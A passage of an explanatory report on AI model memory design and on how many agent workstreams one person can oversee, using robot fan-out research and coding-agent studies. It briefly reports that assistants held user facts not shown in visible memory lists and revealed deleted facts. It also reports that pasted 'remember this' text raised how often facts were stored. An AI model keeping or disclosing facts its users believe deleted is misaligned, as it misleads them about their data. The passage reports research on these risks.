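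Separate stores go further, because an assistant that can't open the hiring notes while it works on the grant report can't copy anything from them. The access limits that protect the files could also protect the notes. PersistBench and CIMemories both gave models one pool of memories, so neither tests separate stores. The benefit follows from the design, as does the drawback that useful facts can't move between workstreams either. Separation also doesn't address outdated notes or sycophantic answers within a workstream.

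Labels are more flexible. Each note could carry an expiry date and a list of the people or workstreams that may receive it. How well this works depends largely on whether software enforces the label or the model only reads it. A label that the model only reads is one more instruction, and in CIMemories the instructions to protect privacy also led GPT-5 to leave out some necessary facts. Software that withholds a note from the grant report doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but somebody still has to label the note correctly.

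The manager could check the notes herself if the assistant let her see them. Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026 with two invented users. After ordinary conversations, Gemini and Copilot showed no stored facts in a list the user could inspect. Across all five assistants, direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the users' facts than the visible lists contained. Even after the researchers had deleted everything, ChatGPT revealed the deleted fact in response to 26.7 per cent of direct questions, compared with 0.6 per cent for Claude and none for Gemini.

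Pasted text can add notes to the assistant's memory that the manager never meant to keep. When the personal facts came in text with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65 per cent of them, up from 40, and Claude stored 47 per cent, up from 31. If an applicant writes "please remember that I take medication at noon" to the manager, the assistant may save that fact when the manager pastes in the message.

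Suppose an assistant works on a grant report and a hiring round. With separate memories, it could schedule interviews without knowing that the funder has moved the report deadline into the same week. With a shared memory, it would have access to information about an applicant's Thursday hospital treatment while working on the grant report, where that information isn't needed.

| Arrangement | Does the deadline reach the hiring round? | Can the treatment reach the grant report? |
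|---|---|---|
| One list | Yes | Yes |
| One list with headings | Yes | Yes, but somewhat less often |
| Separate stores | Only if the manager copies it | No |
| Labels that software enforces | Yes, if the label allows it | Only if the label is wrong |
| Review by the manager | Yes, if she keeps the note | Yes, if she can't see the note or misses it |

The assistant can avoid much of the conflict by sharing the consequence of a fact without the reason behind it. The people running the hiring round need to know only that the manager is busy from the 12th to the 14th, and whoever schedules the interviews needs to know only to avoid Thursdays. If the appointment is delayed, the funder needs the new start date but no one's health information. Separate memory stores with a small shared calendar would cover all three cases.

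For less obvious facts, Horvitz's threshold for acting can set the default. Sharing a deadline needlessly does little harm, so the assistant should share deadlines unless the manager blocks them, even when another workstream probably doesn't need them. The assistant should be almost certain that another workstream needs a health detail before sharing it, because a mistake can do serious harm. Health details should therefore stay where they are unless the manager releases them.

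## How many workstreams can one person direct at once?

Each time the research manager releases a note, answers a question or checks a table, she spends a few minutes on one workstream and can't attend to the others. If the assistant works on the grant report, the hiring round and the dataset at the same time, she is in effect supervising three agents. Robotics researchers faced the same problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to direct several robots. Their formula gives a first estimate of how many agents she could manage.

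### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) observes that a robot's performance tends to fall the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time is how long a person can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on an agent before they can leave it alone again. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can direct at once.

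Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the manager's attention. A full cycle lasts 25 minutes and takes up 5 of hers, so the agent needs a fifth of her attention and five such agents would need all of it:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (20 + 5) / 5 = 5

She would leave the first agent, spend 5 minutes on each of the other four, and return to the first just as its 20 minutes ran out.

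*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, dividing activity time (how long a robot does useful work after a command) by interaction time. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time includes the interaction, and the two formulas give the same result. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its activity time is only the neglect time. Much office work is like the factory case, because the assistant usually makes no progress on a budget table while the manager is reading it. She could still look after five agents, but on average only four would be working.

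A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer, but the robot achieves less. They also warn that a capable robot may need such elaborate instructions that the operator loses more time than they gain. If the manager writes a 30-minute brief that lets the assistant work for an hour, her fan-out is 90/30, or 3, compared with 5 for the agent that needed a short visit every 20 minutes.

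The formula assumes identical agents with independent tasks, and even then Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat it as an upper limit. For a mixed team, they ask whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to deal with the others. Here is that test with some invented times for the manager's workstreams:

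| Workstream | Works alone for | Needs a visit of | Visits to the other two take | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant report | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | Yes |
| Hiring round | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 35 minutes | No |
| Dataset | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes |

The three workstreams need 20, 33 and 40 per cent of her attention. Although that adds up to only 93 per cent, their timing conflicts. One visit to the dataset takes 20 minutes, but the hiring agent can work alone for only 10, so she would have to break off in the middle of the analysis or leave the hiring agent waiting.

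### Switching and waiting

So far, the manager has moved from one agent to the next without any delay. Suppose she needs 3 minutes at the start of each visit to remember where the work stood. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance can keep falling during this "switching interval", so the operator should start catching up before the neglect time runs out. If she does, the cycle still lasts 25 minutes but each visit takes 8 minutes of her time:

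Fan-out = (20 + 5) / (5 + 3) = 25/8 ≈ 3

If she starts catching up only when the agent stops, the cycle lasts 28 minutes and the calculation gives 3.5 agents. She can still direct three, but each is idle for longer.

Now suppose she is willing to leave an agent alone for only 10 minutes, although it could work for 20. Fan-out becomes 15/8, or just under 2. Two agents would need 16 minutes of her attention in every 15, so she would fall slightly behind.

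This extension of the formula is only an illustration. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo describe two published models that go further. Cummings and colleagues include the time robots spend waiting for the operator, and Goodrich and colleagues include switching costs and teams of different robots. The illustration includes a fixed switching cost but no waiting time, so it is too optimistic whenever two agents need attention at once.

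A standard queueing calculation gives an idea of how much waiting could matter. Suppose the original five agents work for 20 minutes and need 5 minutes of attention on average, with no switching cost, but both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). Each agent would then wait about 6 minutes for each visit, and on average about 3.2 agents would be working instead of 4. The manager would also be idle about a fifth of the time, because requests would come in bunches. Her average workload therefore doesn't show whether she can keep up.

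### What happened when people directed simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with races in simulated mazes. Eight people at a time competed for prizes to find ten targets, and each had 18 robots available, far more than they could use. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second kind bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a path around those nearby. Fan-out was the average number of robots active at once:

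| Robot | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% of the maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans around obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out depends on the task as well as the agent. Better robots increased it, and people using planning robots kept nearly twice as many active in the easier maze as in the harder one. A manager who can supervise nine agents while they book rooms may therefore be able to supervise only two while they analyse data.

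Olsen and Wood couldn't time interactions directly, because most of an interaction takes place in the operator's head. Instead, they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out. They predicted that it would be the same for every kind of robot, since all had the same controls, and it did not differ significantly in the two races above.

The interaction time per robot was less steady when Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots. As the average number of active robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the calculated time per robot rose by about 39 per cent. They attribute the rise to the extra monitoring and switching. If they are right, the simple formula overestimates how many agents a manager can direct when the team is large, because each agent she adds slightly increases the time she spends on each of the others.

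Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, deciding what it should do, and giving the command. They think recalling the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. They expect it to be even harder when the robots differ, because the operator also has to adjust to what each one can do. They didn't measure this, but it suggests that moving between a budget and a set of job references would be hard too.

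Adding agents also doesn't help once there is too little work to divide. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, and saw it when all the robots started in one corner and got in one another's way. Similarly, four agents would help little in a hiring round with six applicants.

Fan-out also doesn't measure what the team achieves. Whetten and colleagues ran a simulated search for bombs in which people who worked in pairs each kept 2.19 robots active, compared with 3.47 for people working alone. People in pairs found 3.56 bombs each and people alone found 5. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight people working alone, that is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that performance did not suffer. There is stronger evidence that people in pairs had capacity to spare. In a harder version with more robots, they answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated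 commander than people working alone.

### How long will a person leave an agent alone?

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random in a maze and timing it until it reached its goal or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot early if they saw it heading for a dead end. Many also set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to get around obstacles.

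Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time combines how long the robot can work unaided with how long the person thinks it can, and that researchers should measure the two separately. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the difference between the two grows. In their study, the new model was more accurate than the two most widely used earlier models, which both overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the new model also outperformed two earlier models in a different test setting.

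The person's estimate can be too high as well as too low. Return to an agent that can really work for 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes of attention, ignore switching, and suppose that it makes no progress while the manager is with it:

| She leaves each agent for | Agents she can visit in turn | Agents doing useful work, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| 40 minutes | 9 | 4 |

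If she leaves each agent alone for 40 minutes, she can run nine, but they do no more useful work than five did, because each agent still does only 20 minutes of useful work between visits. An office agent may also do worse than a robot that stops at a wall, because if it has misunderstood the funder's rules, it may spend another 20 minutes filling in tables that she will have to find and undo. Better trust calibration would therefore bring the number of agents she runs closer to the useful number.

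Neglect time is easy to confuse with the 50 per cent time horizon, a measure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. It differs from neglect time in several ways:

- It counts human working time, not the time for which the agent runs. If an assistant does an eight-hour analysis in 20 minutes, the manager can leave it for 20 minutes at most before it needs something else to do.
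- It is set at a 50 per cent success rate. A manager who needs 95 per cent of her tables to be right would have to give the assistant much shorter tasks.
- It says nothing about attention. Two models with the same horizon could need very different amounts of briefing and checking.

A longer time horizon could still increase neglect time, since a model that can do longer tasks may need fewer instructions. But the manager can't use the time horizon as the neglect time in the fan-out formula. Like a faster robot, a faster model could even have a shorter neglect time, because it would finish its work and need new instructions sooner.

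### Several coding agents at once

Programmers were among the first to supervise several AI agents in their daily work. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, in June 2026. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one could hand out small, separate fixes across 20 cloud sessions.

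The developers had started running agents in parallel to avoid sitting idle while one worked. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. Another described answering questions from five or six agents almost constantly, which "becomes like you're doing full-time coding again". Developers were most likely to miss the signals that needed a quick response, such as errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could wait until someone happened to look.

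Most of them split the work so that no two agents changed the same files. One developer found that when agents did overlap, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. The fan-out formula assumes that robots work independently, so it also leaves out the time lost when agents interfere with each other.

Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, that identifies which tasks depend on one another, logs what each agent does, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small, specified pieces of work, such as fixing a bug) with the tool, and 20 minutes to complete six tickets in another project without it. The researchers varied whether developers used the tool first or second, and which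 project they used it on.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
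| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

Developers completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute with the tool and used about one more agent at their peak. In terms of the fan-out formula, the tool seems to have made it quicker to choose which agent to visit and to recall what that agent was doing. But it did not make developers feel better able to correct an agent, and nine of the 16 said it made no difference to how easily they could verify the output.

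The lack of improvement in control may be connected to the gains. Some developers said that tracking the work by hand had helped them remember it. When the tool tracked it for them, one spoke of "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. These comments come from a few people, and with 16 participants the experiment could have missed a modest change in control in either direction.

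The main weakness is that nobody had to review the code. The researchers checked only that each reported ticket matched a real change in the program, so the 63 per cent figure excludes what may be the slowest part of the job. The experiment also compared two ways of running agents in parallel. It can't show whether either is better than finishing one ticket at a time, or whether the extra agent contributed to the gain. All six tickets in a session belonged to the same small project, so switching between them was about as easy as it could be.

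### Who checks the extra work?

In most software companies, a programmer submits finished changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before the changes join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

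The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while software reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19 per cent. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, which is consistent with the approval habits already described.

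The company undid or repaired merged changes no more often than before. This is some evidence that the lighter reviewing did little harm, although these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, but not of exactly how much, because they did not assign it at random. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

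The people who produce the most code may have the smallest share of it reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference between these contributors and others.

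The fan-out formula includes only the attention of the person directing the agents. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers bore much of the burden. Similarly, the manager might comfortably run four agents that draft interview questions, letters and summaries, but leave the other two panel members with twice as much to read.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra work reaches users. They matched over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The estimated effects of adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at each stage:

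| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate from the pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and when it is below 1, even unlimited AI output produces only a limited gain. Suppose a chapter of the grant report takes five hours to draft and three to check and clear with colleagues. If drafting took no time, each chapter would still take three hours, so the manager could finish at most 2.7 times as many.

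The figure for projects bears most directly on the third step of the designers' claim. Developers with AI worked on 50 per cent more projects, which suggests that they spread their work more widely, but they released only 30 per cent more software. One product may occupy several GitHub projects, so a project is not quite the same as a workstream. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so when they were becoming busier for other reasons. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on recent activity and by running the same test on tools without AI.

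### Which of these times could memory change?

Memory could clearly shorten the briefing, as it did in the tests at Apple. It could also shorten switching, if the assistant gives the manager an accurate summary of where the work stands. It might lengthen neglect time, because an assistant that remembers the budget codes doesn't have to stop to ask for them.

It is harder to see how memory would shorten checking, which Olsen and Wood don't list as a separate part of an interaction. In their mazes, a robot had either touched a target or not, but the manager has to read a chapter to judge whether it is any good. Memory gives her more to check if she also has to confirm that the assistant used up-to-date notes.

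To see how much this matters, divide the earlier 5 minutes of attention into 2 for briefing and 3 for checking, and keep the 3 minutes for switching. The other rows are equally invented:

| Change | Works alone | Briefing | Checking | Switching | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| No briefing | 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Switching also halved | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
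| Also works alone for longer | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| The same, with more output to check | 30 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Only the briefing removed, but careful checking | 20 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 2.3 |

In the last row, memory has eliminated briefing, but the manager can direct fewer agents than she could at the start because she has to read their work carefully.

Checking also limits how much she can gain from a longer neglect time. Suppose that every minute of the agent's work needs k minutes of checking, and ignore briefing and switching altogether. If the agent works alone for N minutes:

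Fan-out = (N + kN) / kN = 1 + 1/k

The result no longer depends on N. If every 20 minutes of work needs 3 minutes of checking, k is 0.15 and fan-out can't exceed about 7.7, even if the agent works alone all week. If checking takes half as long as the work, the limit is 3.

If people read everything their agents produced, the limit would be about 1.1 or 1.2 workstreams. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while adults read about 5.3, so reading one minute's output would take six to nine minutes. Agents also spend time running commands, and much of their output isn't worth reading, but anyone who directs several busy agents must be leaving most of their output unread. Memory will raise the limit only if it helps people decide what they can safely skip, for example by recording which tables the accounts office has already verified.

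### From similar tasks to unrelated workstreams

When one person directs robots in a maze or agents working on tickets in one program, the agents are alike, the person has a single goal, and failures often show quickly because a robot stops or a test fails. The manager's workstreams differ in ways that would probably change each part of the calculation.

Switching should take the manager longer than it takes a developer, who is still thinking about the same program when moving between two tickets. The manager has to put aside a statistical argument and remember what a referee said about an applicant. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the 20-minute sessions in the ParallelPilot experiment were too short to show how hard it is to return to work after several days.

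Unrelated workstreams may interfere with one another less. An agent drafting the budget and an agent booking interviews are unlikely to edit the same file, so the manager might avoid some of the reconciling that troubled the developers. Two of the 14 interviewees kept parallel agents in entirely separate projects. But workstreams that share no files can still share people and dates, so an agent with access to only one of them can still cause a clash.

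Developers and robot operators can sometimes save attention by giving one command to several agents. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that directing robots in groups was necessary for large teams but made individual robots harder to observe and direct. A manager could tell a group of agents to shorten all the letters to applicants, but few useful commands would apply equally to a letter, a budget and a script.

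The formula also gives unrealistically high answers for slow work. Suppose the hiring agent sends invitations, waits three working days for replies and then needs 10 minutes of attention. With eight-hour days, fan-out is (1,440 + 10)/10, or 145 hiring rounds at once. Nobody could run that many, because people would struggle to remember them all and the replies would not arrive at regular intervals. For this kind of work, the manager's limit is more likely to depend on how often several workstreams need her at the same time than on her average load.

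Finally, the formula assumes that she only supervises. If she keeps half her day for her own work, as she should if she must stay in practice at writing reports, the 25/8 agents of the earlier example become about 1.6. She could then keep one agent running comfortably, and a second only if she let it wait.
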